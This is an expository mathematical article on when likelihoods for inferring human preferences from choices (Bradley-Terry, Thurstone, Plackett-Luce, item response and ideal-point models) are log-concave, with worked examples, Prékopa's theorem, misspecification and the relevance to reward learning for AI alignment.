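# Log-concave likelihoods and the reliability of inferring human preferences from choices

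## How are preferences inferred from choices, and what does log-concavity mean?

Preference inference means estimating how much a person values different options from the choices they make among them. Economists study it as revealed preference, psychologists as scaling, and machine learning researchers as reward learning or inverse reinforcement learning. The reward, or utility, of an option is a number representing how much the person values it. An observer sees only the person's choices, so inferring the rewards requires a probability model of choice, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for any rewards the person might have. The usual method is to find the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

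Some of these models are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices, treated as a function of the unknown rewards, never bends upward. The search for the best rewards then can't get stuck on a false peak, and under further conditions a slightly wrong model of the person produces only slightly wrong rewards. The second consequence is why log-concavity matters for AI alignment. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behavior has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate, and their reassuring answer depends on assuming log-concavity.

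### Rewards, noise and the response function

If a person always picks the option with the higher reward, their choices reveal only the order of the rewards, not their sizes, because doubling or cubing every reward would leave every choice unchanged. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that when choices are noise-free, any increasing transformation of a utility that fits the data fits equally well. A single best estimate is therefore useless, and it makes sense to return a set of utilities instead.

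People choose inconsistently, and how inconsistent they are is evidence of how strong their preferences are. Someone who takes tea over coffee 95 times in 100 presumably sees a bigger difference between them than someone who takes tea 55 times in 100. But inferring the size of that difference from how often they choose tea depends entirely on an assumption about where the inconsistency comes from.

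The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied such an assumption in 1927. A judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the excellence the judge perceives in a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. In present-day terms this is a random utility model: the person adds random noise to each option's reward and picks the highest total. With rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ and noises $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, the person picks A when $r_A+\varepsilon_A > r_B+\varepsilon_B$, which is to say when $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A < r_A-r_B$. So

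$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F(r_A - r_B),$$

where $F(d)$ is the probability that the difference of the two noises falls below $d$. The curve $F$ is the response function. It turns a reward gap into a choice probability, climbing from 0 when B is far better to 1 when A is far better.

Thurstone assumed the noise was normal (a bell curve). In the simplest version, Case V, the noise has the same spread for every option, and the reward gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times the normal score of the observed proportion. If the judge prefers A in 70% of comparisons, the normal score is 0.52 and the gap is 0.74 standard deviations of the noise on a single option. Normality was part of how Thurstone defined the psychological scale, not a finding about minds. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and spaced it so that the noise would be normal.

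The Bradley-Terry model uses a different curve. Each option has a positive strength $\gamma$, and A wins with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, though Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, $r=\ln\gamma$, the formula becomes

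$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so the response function is the logistic curve, an S shape very close to Thurstone's. To train a reward model for a language model, developers usually show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust a neural network so that the scores it gives the answers make the people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

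### Seven choices out of ten

Suppose a person compares A with B ten times and picks A seven times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, what is the reward gap $d=r_A-r_B$?

If the ten choices are independent, the probability of the record is the product of ten factors, seven equal to $F(d)$ and three equal to $1-F(d)$. Read as a function of $d$ with the data held fixed, this product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is

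$$\ell(d) = 7\ln F(d) + 3\ln\bigl(1-F(d)\bigr) = 7d - 10\ln(1+e^{d}).$$

Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the $d$ at which $\ell$ is highest. The slope of $\ell$ is $7-10F(d)$, which is zero exactly when $F(d)=0.7$. Solving for $d$ gives $d=\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85.

The log-likelihood $\ell$ has no other peak because its second derivative, $-10F(d)(1-F(d))$, is negative everywhere. Its slope therefore keeps falling as $d$ increases, from close to $+7$ for very negative $d$ to close to $-3$ for very positive $d$, and can cross zero only once. The value of $\ell$ is about $-10.1$ at $d=-1$, $-6.9$ at $d=0$, $-6.1$ at the peak and $-7.3$ at $d=2$.

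Taking the logarithm does not move the peak, since the logarithm is an increasing function. What it does is turn the product into a sum, and this is where concavity becomes useful. A sum of concave functions is concave. So if the log-probability of every single choice is concave in the rewards, the log-likelihood of the whole data set is concave too, whether it holds ten comparisons or ten million. The same argument covers many options at once. If $w_{ij}$ counts how often option $i$ beat option $j$, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is

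$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left[r_i-\ln\left(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\right)\right].$$

Each bracket is a linear function of the rewards minus a function that bends upward, so it bends downward or not at all. Hunter gives the proof.

Adding log-concave probabilities, unlike adding their logarithms, does not always preserve log-concavity. For example, the average of two bell curves that are far apart has two peaks, and a log-concave function can have only one.

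### Concave, log-concave, strictly and strongly log-concave

A function $g$ is concave if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$g(tx+(1-t)y)\ \ge\ t\,g(x)+(1-t)\,g(y).$$

The graph of a concave function is shaped like a dome or a tent, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes above it. This means that no point can be higher than a local peak. If there were a higher point, the straight line from the peak to that point would start rising at once, and the graph, which can't lie below the line, would have to rise too.

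A positive function $f$ is log-concave if $\ln f$ is concave. Without logarithms, the condition is

$$f(tx+(1-t)y)\ \ge\ f(x)^{t}\,f(y)^{1-t}.$$

Log-concavity is a weaker condition than concavity. A bell curve is not concave, because it bends upward in its tails, but it is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. The logistic response function is also log-concave without being concave. It bends upward on its left half, but its logarithm rises almost in a straight line, curves near zero and then flattens out, never bending upward.

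A function is strictly log-concave if the inequality is strict,

$$f(tx+(1-t)y)\ >\ f(x)^{t}\,f(y)^{1-t},$$

whenever $x$ and $y$ differ and $t$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The picture is a dome with no flat panels. The Laplace density, proportional to $e^{-|x|}$, is log-concave but fails this test, since its logarithm is a tent with two straight sides.

Strong log-concavity puts a number on the bending. A function $f$ is strongly log-concave if for some fixed $c>0$

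$$\ln f(x)+\frac{c}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\ \text{ is concave.}$$

A density is strongly log-concave if its log stays concave even after you add an upward-opening quadratic bowl of some fixed curvature $c > 0$. In one dimension, this means that the curvature of the log, defined as its second derivative with the sign reversed, is at least $c$ everywhere. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, illustrate the difference between strict and strong log-concavity with two examples. The normal density with variance $v$ is strongly log-concave because its log has constant curvature $1/v$. The logistic density $p$ is strictly but not strongly log-concave because the curvature of its log, $2p(x)$, is positive everywhere but approaches zero in the tails.

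The likelihood from the ten comparisons behaves like the logistic density. Its curvature is 2.5 at a gap of zero, 2.1 at the peak and about 0.07 at a gap of 5. No positive $c$ is a lower bound on the curvature for all gaps, but one exists if the designer limits the size of the gap.

### Which function has to be log-concave?

People use "log-concave" to describe three functions that are easily confused. The noise density is a function of the size of the noise. The response function is a function of the reward gap. The likelihood is a function of the parameters the designer is trying to find, with the data held fixed. For inference, only the likelihood needs to be log-concave.

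If the noise density is log-concave, so is the response function $F$ (the next section covers which distributions qualify). The likelihood is log-concave if $F$ and $1-F$ are both log-concave and each reward gap is a linear function of the parameters. The condition on $1-F$ is there because the data include choices of B as well as A. The gap $r_A-r_B$ is linear when the parameters are the rewards themselves, but generally not when they are the weights of a neural network.

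In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe warn against confusing a log-likelihood that is concave in the parameters for fixed data with a density that is log-concave in the data for fixed parameters. Their example is a normal distribution with an unknown covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. Every normal density is log-concave, but the log-likelihood is not concave in the covariance matrix. It becomes concave when written in terms of the inverse of that matrix.

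The Bradley-Terry model has the same quirk. In terms of the strengths, the log-probability that A beats B is $\ln\gamma_A-\ln(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$, which is convex in $\gamma_B$. It becomes concave when the strengths are replaced by rewards, $r=\ln\gamma$. This change of variables doesn't alter the probabilities or the best-fitting model. Log-concavity therefore depends on how a model's parameters are written as well as on the model itself, so a claim that a model is log-concave is incomplete unless it specifies the parameters.

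### The assumed model and the human process

Everything so far concerns the assumed model, the formula the designer uses for inference. This model only approximates the human process, the way people actually make choices. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is provably log-concave in the rewards, however strangely a person chooses, but whether the human process is log-concave depends on how people actually choose. Hong and colleagues' bound on the error in the inferred reward requires both to be strongly log-concave.

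A mismatch between the two is called misspecification, and *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a simple example. A simulated person moves through a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person is myopic, looking at most four steps ahead, and heads for the bottom reward because it is the only one in view. The designer assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who sees the whole grid and picks better plans with exponentially higher probability (with two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula). Such a person would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. The designer therefore concludes that the person values the bottom reward at least about as much as the top one, when the person may not have seen the top one.

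To measure how wrong an assumed model is, Hong and colleagues use the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a choice between two options, let $p$ be the probability that the person picks A and $q$ the probability under the assumed model. Then

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the person picks A 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.6)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.4)$, or about 0.022. It rises to 0.082 if the model predicts 50% and falls to zero if it predicts 70%. The order of the two arguments matters. If the person picks A 70% of the time and the model predicts 99%, the divergence is 0.78, but swapping those figures gives 0.31. If the model gives probability zero to a choice the person sometimes makes, the divergence is infinite.

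Maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the observed shares, because the log-likelihood per observation equals a constant minus that divergence. In the seven-out-of-ten example, the log-likelihood at the peak exceeds its value at $d=0$ by 0.82, which is ten times the divergence of 0.082 just computed for a model at 50%. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes a method that chooses strengths to minimize a weighted sum, over all pairs, of the divergence between observed win rates and Bradley-Terry probabilities.

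More data therefore will not repair a misspecified model. With unlimited choices, the estimate converges to the rewards that bring the assumed model closest to the human process, which may not be the person's rewards. For example, suppose a person is twice as steady as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with response function $F(2d)$. A true gap of 0.42 between A and B then produces 70% choices of A, and the designer infers a gap of 0.85. At that inferred gap, the assumed model reproduces the person's choices perfectly, so the divergence is zero even though the gap is wrong by a factor of two. Hong and colleagues instead compare the two models at the true reward, where the assumed model predicts 60% choices of A and the divergence is about 0.02.

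If the person is equally steady on every pair, this mistake only changes the units of the rewards, not their ranking. When steadiness varies, it can change the ranking too. Suppose the same person is less sure when comparing A with a third option C, and follows $F(d)$ there. If the true reward gap between A and C is 0.6, the person picks A about 65% of the time. A designer who has seen A beat B 70% of the time and C 65% of the time will rank C above B, but the person's own rewards put B above C.

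## Which models of human choice have a log-concave likelihood?

The designer chooses the assumed model, so they can work out whether its likelihood is log-concave before collecting any choices. This depends on the shape of the noise and on how the unknown parameters enter the rewards. Most commonly used noise distributions are log-concave, and the exceptions below have heavy tails. The way the parameters enter is a bigger problem, because the reward gaps are often not linear in them.

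### The logistic curve

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. If the reward gap is $z$, the log-probability that the person picks the first option is $\ln\sigma(z)=-\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating once gives

$$\frac{d}{dz}\ln\sigma(z)=\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}=1-\sigma(z),$$

and differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\ln\sigma(z)=-\sigma(z)\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr).$$

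This second derivative is negative for every $z$, because $\sigma(z)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The person picks the other option with probability $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, whose logarithm has the same second derivative. A comparison therefore adds the same curvature to the log-likelihood whichever option the person picks.

Designers often write the reward as a weighted sum of an option's features and try to infer the weights $\theta$. If $x$ is the difference between the two options' features, the gap is $z=\theta\cdot x$. The second derivative of the log-probability in any direction $v$ is then $-\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))(v\cdot x)^2$, which is never positive. It is zero when moving the weights in direction $v$ doesn't change the gap, because the comparison provides no information about the weights in that direction.

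With more than two options, the usual extension gives option $i$ the probability $p_i=e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. Its logarithm is $r_i-\ln\sum_j e^{r_j}$, and the second derivative of this along a direction $v$ is minus the variance of the numbers $v_j$, weighted by the probabilities $p_j$. A variance can't be negative, so this model is log-concave too. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. The ranking's probability is a product of log-concave factors, so it is also log-concave.

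### Two outcomes and ordered categories

For noise of other shapes, the statistician John Pratt published two general conditions in 1981. When a person chooses between two options, the likelihood is log-concave if $F$ and $1-F$ are both log-concave. When a person answers on an ordered scale ("A is much better", "A is slightly better", "about the same" and so on), the likelihood is log-concave if the noise density $f=F'$ is log-concave. The second condition is stronger and implies the first.

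To see why an ordered scale needs more, suppose the person perceives the gap with noise, as $d+\varepsilon$, and reports the category whose interval contains it. If the category runs from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(a<d+\varepsilon\le b)=F(b-d)-F(a-d),$$

the area under the noise density between $a-d$ and $b-d$. For a narrow category this is close to the width times the height of the density, so any dent in the density shows up in the likelihood.

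For example, let the noise density be the average of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at $-1.2$ and $1.2$. $F$ and $1-F$ are log-concave, so the likelihood of a choice between two options is too. But the density dips in the middle, from 0.213 at $\pm1$ to 0.194 at zero. Suppose the person says "about the same" when the perceived gap is within 0.1 of zero. The probability of that answer is about 0.039 if the true gap is 0, and about 0.043 if it is 1 or $-1$. Its likelihood therefore has two peaks, one on each side of zero, and is not log-concave.

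Pratt's density condition also covers scales whose cut points are unknown and must be estimated with the other parameters. Psychologists had a version of this condition earlier. In *A General Model for Free-Response Data*, Samejima (1972) asked which kinds of test answers always give a single best estimate of a person's ability. She proved that every category of an ordered scale does so if the log-density is concave, and showed that the normal and logistic curves meet this condition. She also showed that raising either curve to any positive power gives another curve that meets it, so the response function need not be symmetric.

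### Prékopa's theorem and whole rankings

The general tool behind these results is a theorem that András Prékopa and several other mathematicians proved independently in the 1970s. Suppose $p(x,y)$ is log-concave in $x$ and $y$ jointly. Then the function that remains after integrating out $x$,

$$q(y)=\int p(x,y)\,dx,$$

is log-concave in $y$. Averaging log-concave functions can destroy log-concavity, as the two distant bell curves of the previous section showed. Prékopa's theorem rules this out by requiring joint log-concavity, which is more than log-concavity in $y$ for each fixed $x$.

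Saumard and Wellner give a short proof for the case where $x$ and $y$ are single numbers. Take the slices of $p$ at two values of $y$, and call them $f(x)$ and $g(x)$. Call the slice at the midpoint $h(x)$. Joint log-concavity means that $h\bigl(\tfrac{s+t}{2}\bigr)\ge\sqrt{f(s)\,g(t)}$ for all $s$ and $t$. Rescale so that $f$ and $g$ each have area 1. Now let $s$ and $t$ move rightward together so that, at each moment, a fraction $\tau$ of the area of $f$ lies to the left of $s$ and the same fraction of the area of $g$ lies to the left of $t$. Then $f(s)s'=1$ and $g(t)t'=1$, where the primes are rates of change in $\tau$. The area of $h$ is

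$$\int_0^1 h\Bigl(\frac{s+t}{2}\Bigr)\frac{s'+t'}{2}\,d\tau\ \ge\ \int_0^1\sqrt{f(s)g(t)}\sqrt{s't'}\,d\tau=1,$$

because an ordinary average is at least as large as a geometric one. So the middle slice has at least the geometric mean of the areas of the outer two, which is log-concavity at the midpoint.

To apply this to choices, let $x$ be the noise, which nobody observes, and $y$ the rewards. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, used it to prove that full rankings have a concave log-likelihood in any random utility model with log-concave noise. Suppose a person ranks A over B over C. This happens when

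$$r_A+\varepsilon_A\ge r_B+\varepsilon_B\quad\text{and}\quad r_B+\varepsilon_B\ge r_C+\varepsilon_C.$$

The three rewards and three noises can be treated as the coordinates of a point in six dimensions. Both inequalities are linear in these coordinates, so the points that satisfy them form a convex set. The function that equals the joint density of the noise on this set and zero elsewhere is log-concave in all six coordinates. Integrating it over the noise gives the probability of the ranking, which is log-concave in the rewards by Prékopa's theorem. The log-likelihood of several independent rankings is the sum of their log-probabilities, so it is concave.

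This argument doesn't require computing the integral. The noise can have a different shape for each option, or be correlated across options, as long as its joint density is log-concave and the designer fixes that density in advance. If the designer also estimates the spread of the noise, the theorem no longer applies.

The same reasoning applies to incomplete rankings, such as a person's top three out of ten, because they too can be written as linear inequalities. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, consider users who give two stars to some items and one star to others, which orders the groups but not the items inside them. For the Plackett-Luce model, the log-likelihood is still concave, so it has no false peaks. But evaluating it can require too much computation, because it can mean summing over every complete ranking compatible with the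 answers, and ten items have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

The set has to be convex, but some records of a choice give a set that is not. Suppose an observer learns only that a person offered A, B and C did not take A. The person took B or C, and the union of those two cases is not convex. Under the model with $p_i=e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, fix the rewards of A and C at zero and vary the reward of B. The probability of "not A" is 0.532 when B's reward is $-2$, 0.667 when it is 0 and 0.893 when it is 2. Log-concavity would require $0.667^2\approx0.444$ to be at least $0.532\times0.893\approx0.475$, and it is smaller. This problem does not arise if the observer knows which option the person took.

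The theorem lets the designer choose the noise by how well it fits. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted Plackett-Luce and a model with normal noise to an election data set and to people's rankings of sushi. Except when there were few data, the normal model fitted both data sets better, including on predictive likelihood.

### Cutting rankings into pairs

Plackett-Luce is the only random utility model known to have a simple formula for the probability of a full ranking. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, avoid needing such a formula by splitting each ranking into pairs and maximizing a weighted sum of the pairs' log-probabilities. This sum is not a true log-likelihood, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent, but it is concave if every pair's log-probability is concave. That requires only that $F$ and $1-F$ be log-concave,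 where $F$ is the distribution function of the difference between two options' noises. This is Pratt's condition for two outcomes.

Zhao and Xia's theorem, as they word it, instead requires a strictly log-concave distribution function for each option's own noise. Their proof uses strictly log-concave densities, and the weaker wording isn't enough. A counterexample is noise with the distribution function

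$$G(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\bigl(\sqrt{x^2+1}-x\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

Its logarithm is strictly concave, and its density is positive everywhere. But the probability of a noise above $x$ shrinks only like $1/(4x^2)$ as $x$ grows. The difference of two such noises has tails that shrink equally slowly on both sides, and a response function with such tails can't be log-concave, for the reason given below for the Cauchy distribution. The theorem does hold for noise with a log-concave density, such as the normal noise that Zhao and Xia use in their experiments.

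A concave objective can also peak away from the true rewards. Zhao and Xia worked out which ways of breaking rankings into pairs recover the true rewards from unlimited data. Using all pairs with equal weight works for both Plackett-Luce and normal noise. Using only neighboring pairs in each ranking (first against second, second against third, and so on) gives a concave objective whose peak is generally not at the true rewards, even if the noise model is correct.

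### Which noise distributions qualify

Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, catalog common distributions by whether their densities and distribution functions are log-concave. The table gives their results for the distributions most relevant here, along with the response function for two options whose noise is drawn independently from each distribution.

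| Noise | Second derivative of the log-density | Density log-concave? | $F$ and $1-F$ log-concave? | Response function for two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $-1$ | Yes | Yes | Normal curve (Thurstone's model) |
| Logistic | $-2f(x)$ | Yes | Yes | A log-concave S curve |
| Gumbel | $-e^{-x}$ | Yes | Yes | Logistic curve (Bradley-Terry) |
| Laplace | 0, with a downward kink at the peak | Yes | Yes | A log-concave S curve |
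| Student t, $n$ degrees of freedom | Positive when $\lvert x\rvert>\sqrt n$ | No | No | Heavy-tailed, not log-concave |
| Cauchy | Positive when $\lvert x\rvert>1$ | No | No | Cauchy curve, twice as wide |

The Gumbel distribution is the limiting distribution of the largest of many random draws. The Cauchy distribution is the Student t with one degree of freedom. It looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so a person with Cauchy noise would sometimes make extreme mistakes.

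The Cauchy distribution meets neither the condition for two outcomes nor the density condition, but the literature contains a recurring error on this point. Pratt's abstract lists the t distributions, including the Cauchy, as meeting the first condition but not the second. Azari Soufiani and colleagues name the Cauchy among the noise distributions their results cover, although their theorem requires a log-concave density.

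Its distribution function is $F(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan x$. Far to the left this is close to $1/(\pi\lvert x\rvert)$, so

$$\ln F(x)\approx-\ln\pi-\ln\lvert x\rvert,$$

and the second derivative of the right-hand side is $1/x^2$, which is positive. The logarithm bends upward in the tail. The exact values confirm it. Since $-10$ lies halfway between $-5$ and $-15$, log-concavity would require $F(-10)^2\ge F(-5)F(-15)$. But $F(-10)^2$ is 0.00101 and $F(-5)F(-15)$ is 0.00133.

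Bagnoli and Bergstrom's table agrees, but for the t distributions they only checked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 24 degrees of freedom numerically and had no general proof. A short argument covers every case. If $\ln F$ is concave, its graph lies on or below each of its tangent lines. To the left of any point where the tangent slopes upward, $\ln F$ must therefore fall at least as fast as a straight line, so $F$ must shrink at least exponentially. The distribution function of a t distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom shrinks only like $\lvert x\rvert^{-n}$, which is slower than any exponential. So no t distribution qualifies, and neither does any other response function with a power-law tail.

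This matters when a person's answers conflict. Suppose the designer knows that option L has a reward of $-15$ and option H a reward of $15$, and wants the reward $r$ of a new option. The person prefers the new option to H, but also prefers L to the new option. With a logistic response function, the likelihood has one peak, at $r=0$, halfway between the rewards of L and H. With a Cauchy response function, the likelihood is about 0.00045 at $r=0$ and 0.0087 at both $r=18$ and $r=-18$. It has two peaks, each at a reward that fits one answer and makes the other a fluke. Since people do make slips, someone might reasonably want such a model even though its likelihood can have more than one peak.

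### Test items, ratings and ideal points

Psychologists face the same inference problem when they estimate ability from test answers. In the Rasch model, a person of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta-b)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the person competing against the item. The difference $\theta-b$ is linear in $\theta$ and $b$, so the likelihood is jointly log-concave in all the abilities and difficulties.

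The graded response model extends this to ordered marks or ratings. It sets the probability of reaching category $r$ or higher to $F(\theta-\delta_r)$, where the thresholds $\delta_r$ rise from one category to the next (*What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?*, 2019). When $F$ is logistic, each split of the scale into "below $r$" and "$r$ or above" is a Rasch model. The probability of being in exactly category $r$ is the difference between two neighboring curves, and Pratt's density condition makes it log-concave in the ability and the thresholds jointly.

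The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates, and sets the probability of a correct answer to $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$. The general graded response model also includes discriminations, and *Asymptotic Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that it reduces to the two-parameter model when there are two categories. When the item parameters are known, $a(\theta-b)$ is linear in $\theta$, so the log-likelihood is concave in ability. Joint concavity fails when ability and discrimination are estimated together, because the expression then contains the product of two unknowns, $a\theta$.

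A single wrong answer is enough to show that the likelihood is not jointly log-concave in $a$ and $\theta$. With $b=0$, the probability of a wrong answer is $\sigma(-a\theta)$. This is 0.148 at both $(a,\theta)=(0.5,3.5)$ and $(3.5,0.5)$, but only 0.018 at their midpoint, $(2,2)$. A log-concave function can't be lower at a midpoint than at both endpoints.

The same difficulty arises when a designer wants to infer people's rewards along with how steady their choices are. If $\beta$ measures steadiness, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(\beta(r_A-r_B))$. With one person whose steadiness is constant, the designer can estimate the products $\beta r_A$ and $\beta r_B$ instead and keep log-concavity, at the cost of not knowing the units. That doesn't work when several people share the same rewards but have different unknown levels of steadiness. (Models with a guessing parameter fail for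 a different reason, which a later section takes up.)

Some models that look non-linear turn out to be linear after all. In an ideal-point model, a person has a favorite position and likes options less the farther they are from it. If the person's position is $x$, the options sit at known positions $y_A$ and $y_B$, and the reward is minus the squared distance, then

$$r_A-r_B=-\lVert x-y_A\rVert^2+\lVert x-y_B\rVert^2=2x\cdot(y_A-y_B)-\lVert y_A\rVert^2+\lVert y_B\rVert^2.$$

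The $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel, so the gap is linear in $x$. Any response function that meets Pratt's condition for two outcomes therefore gives a log-concave likelihood. For example, if someone's ideal coffee has $x$ spoons of sugar and the choice is between one spoon and three, the gap is $8-4x$, which is zero at two spoons, halfway between the options.

Whether the likelihood is log-concave depends on the details of the model. If the options' positions are also unknown, the difference in reward between two options contains products of unknowns, as in the two-parameter model, and log-concavity can fail. It also fails if the reward is minus the plain distance between an option and the person's ideal amount $x$. The difference in reward between one spoon and three is then constant below $x=1$, falls between 1 and 3, and is constant again above 3. The log-probability of choosing one spoon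 therefore bends upward at $x=3$, where it stops falling. Log-concavity can also fail when someone judges a single option instead of comparing two. If they reject a coffee with two spoons, it may be too sweet or not sweet enough, so the likelihood of a rejection rises on both sides of $x=2$.

### When the gap is not linear in the parameters

Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove a rule for functions of one variable that explains these failures. If $F$ is a log-concave distribution function and $g$ is a monotonic concave function, then $F(g(\theta))$ is log-concave. So when the person chooses A, a concave gap $g$ gives a log-concave likelihood. When the person chooses B, the gap enters with a minus sign, so the rule requires $-g$ to be concave, and $g$ and $-g$ are both concave only if $g$ is linear.

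The logistic curve leaves a little slack, because its own curvature can absorb some bending of the gap. Differentiating $\ln\sigma(g(\theta))$ and $\ln\sigma(-g(\theta))$ twice shows that both are concave exactly when

$$-(1-\sigma(g))\,(g')^2\ \le\ g''\ \le\ \sigma(g)\,(g')^2.$$

For the likelihood to be log-concave for both choices, the gap can curve a little where it is steep but can't curve where it is flat. This rules out any model in which increasing a parameter first raises the gap and then lowers it, or the reverse.

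Reward models built from neural networks do not have log-concave likelihoods in their weights. The smallest example is a network that multiplies an input by one weight and then by another, which gives the product $a\theta$ from the two-parameter model again. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units (internal nodes) in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change the rewards the network computes. The best set of weights therefore has a swapped version that fits equally well. If the log-likelihood were concave, the average of these two sets of weights would fit at least as well. But in the averaged network the two units are identical and equivalent to a single unit, which generally makes the fit worse.

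The log-likelihood is still concave in the network's scores for the answers. It is also concave in the last layer's weights if the other layers are fixed, because the scores are linear in those weights. Training all the layers may still find good weights, but log-concavity no longer guarantees it.

Planning causes a similar failure even when the reward has only one unknown parameter, $\theta$. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person in the center of a 3 by 3 grid who moves up with a probability proportional to $\exp(\max(\theta,10-\theta))$. Moving up is the best action when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A person would behave like this if moving up led toward two prizes, worth $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, and they always went for the larger one.

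Suppose the only alternative to moving up has a constant value of 6, which matches those intervals. The probability of moving up is then 0.73 at $\theta=3$, 0.27 at $\theta=5$ and 0.73 at $\theta=7$. An observer who sees the person move up learns that $\theta$ is probably low or high, but not which. The noise is ordinary logistic noise, and the likelihood fails to be log-concave only because of the maximum. More generally, the value of any fixed plan is linear in the rewards, but the value of the best plan is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. A model in which people choose actions by the value of the best plan that follows is therefore not log-concave in general.

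The intuition, according to Hong and colleagues, is that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less preferred can't become more preferred again. They consider this natural for many kinds of behavior, though the grid violates it. But a model can have this property and still not be log-concave. With Cauchy noise, raising an option's reward always makes the person more likely to choose it, yet the log-likelihood curves upward in one tail.

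Whether planning breaks log-concavity also depends on what the observer records. Suppose moves are deterministic and the person chooses each complete path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If that total is linear in the parameters, the probability of a path has the same form as the probability of a choice among many options, and it is log-concave. In the two-prize version of the grid, the likelihood is log-concave if the observer records the whole path to a prize, but not if the observer sees only the first step up.

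## Does log-concavity guarantee a single answer?

Log-concavity alone does not guarantee a single answer. If the log-likelihood is concave, rewards that no small change can improve fit the data as well as any others. But there may be no finite rewards that achieve the best fit, or several sets of rewards may achieve it equally well. The rewards may also not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine them uniquely. Whether these problems arise depends on which options people compared, which ones they chose, and a few conventions.

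Three concave functions of one variable show that these questions are separate. The function $-x^2$ has a single highest point. A constant function reaches its highest value everywhere. The function $-e^{-x}$ rises toward zero without ever reaching it, so it has no highest point.

### No false peaks

A concave function, being dome-shaped, has no point higher than a local peak. In symbols, if $\hat r$ were a local peak of the log-likelihood $\ell$ and another reward vector $r'$ fitted better, then for every $t$ between 0 and 1,

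$$\ell\bigl((1-t)\hat r+t r'\bigr)\ \ge\ (1-t)\,\ell(\hat r)+t\,\ell(r')\ >\ \ell(\hat r).$$

Taking $t$ small gives higher points as close to $\hat r$ as you like, so $\hat r$ could not be a local peak.

By the same inequality, if two reward vectors both reach the maximum, every mixture of them does too. The best fits therefore form a convex set, such as a point, a line or a flat region, and never two separate regions. Azari Soufiani and colleagues conclude that if no best fit contains a tie, all of them give the same ranking, although the gaps between rewards may differ. This is because if two best fits ranked A and B in opposite orders, some mixture of them would give A and B equal rewards, and that mixture would also be a best fit.

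If $\ell$ is smooth, any point where it is level in every direction is also a global maximum. This matters for algorithms that are only guaranteed to stop at a level point. Hunter mentions examples of a popular family of such algorithms stopping at saddle points, which are level but not peaks. A concave function has no saddle points.

### Shift and scale

Choices depend only on reward gaps, so adding the same number to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. The log-likelihood is flat in that direction, however much data there is. Designers remove this freedom by convention, for instance by setting one option's reward to zero. For the Bradley-Terry model, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any constraint of the form $\alpha\cdot r=0$ in which the entries of $\alpha$ do not sum to zero. Requiring $r_A-r_B=0$ would not work,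 because it restricts a gap and still lets all the rewards shift together.

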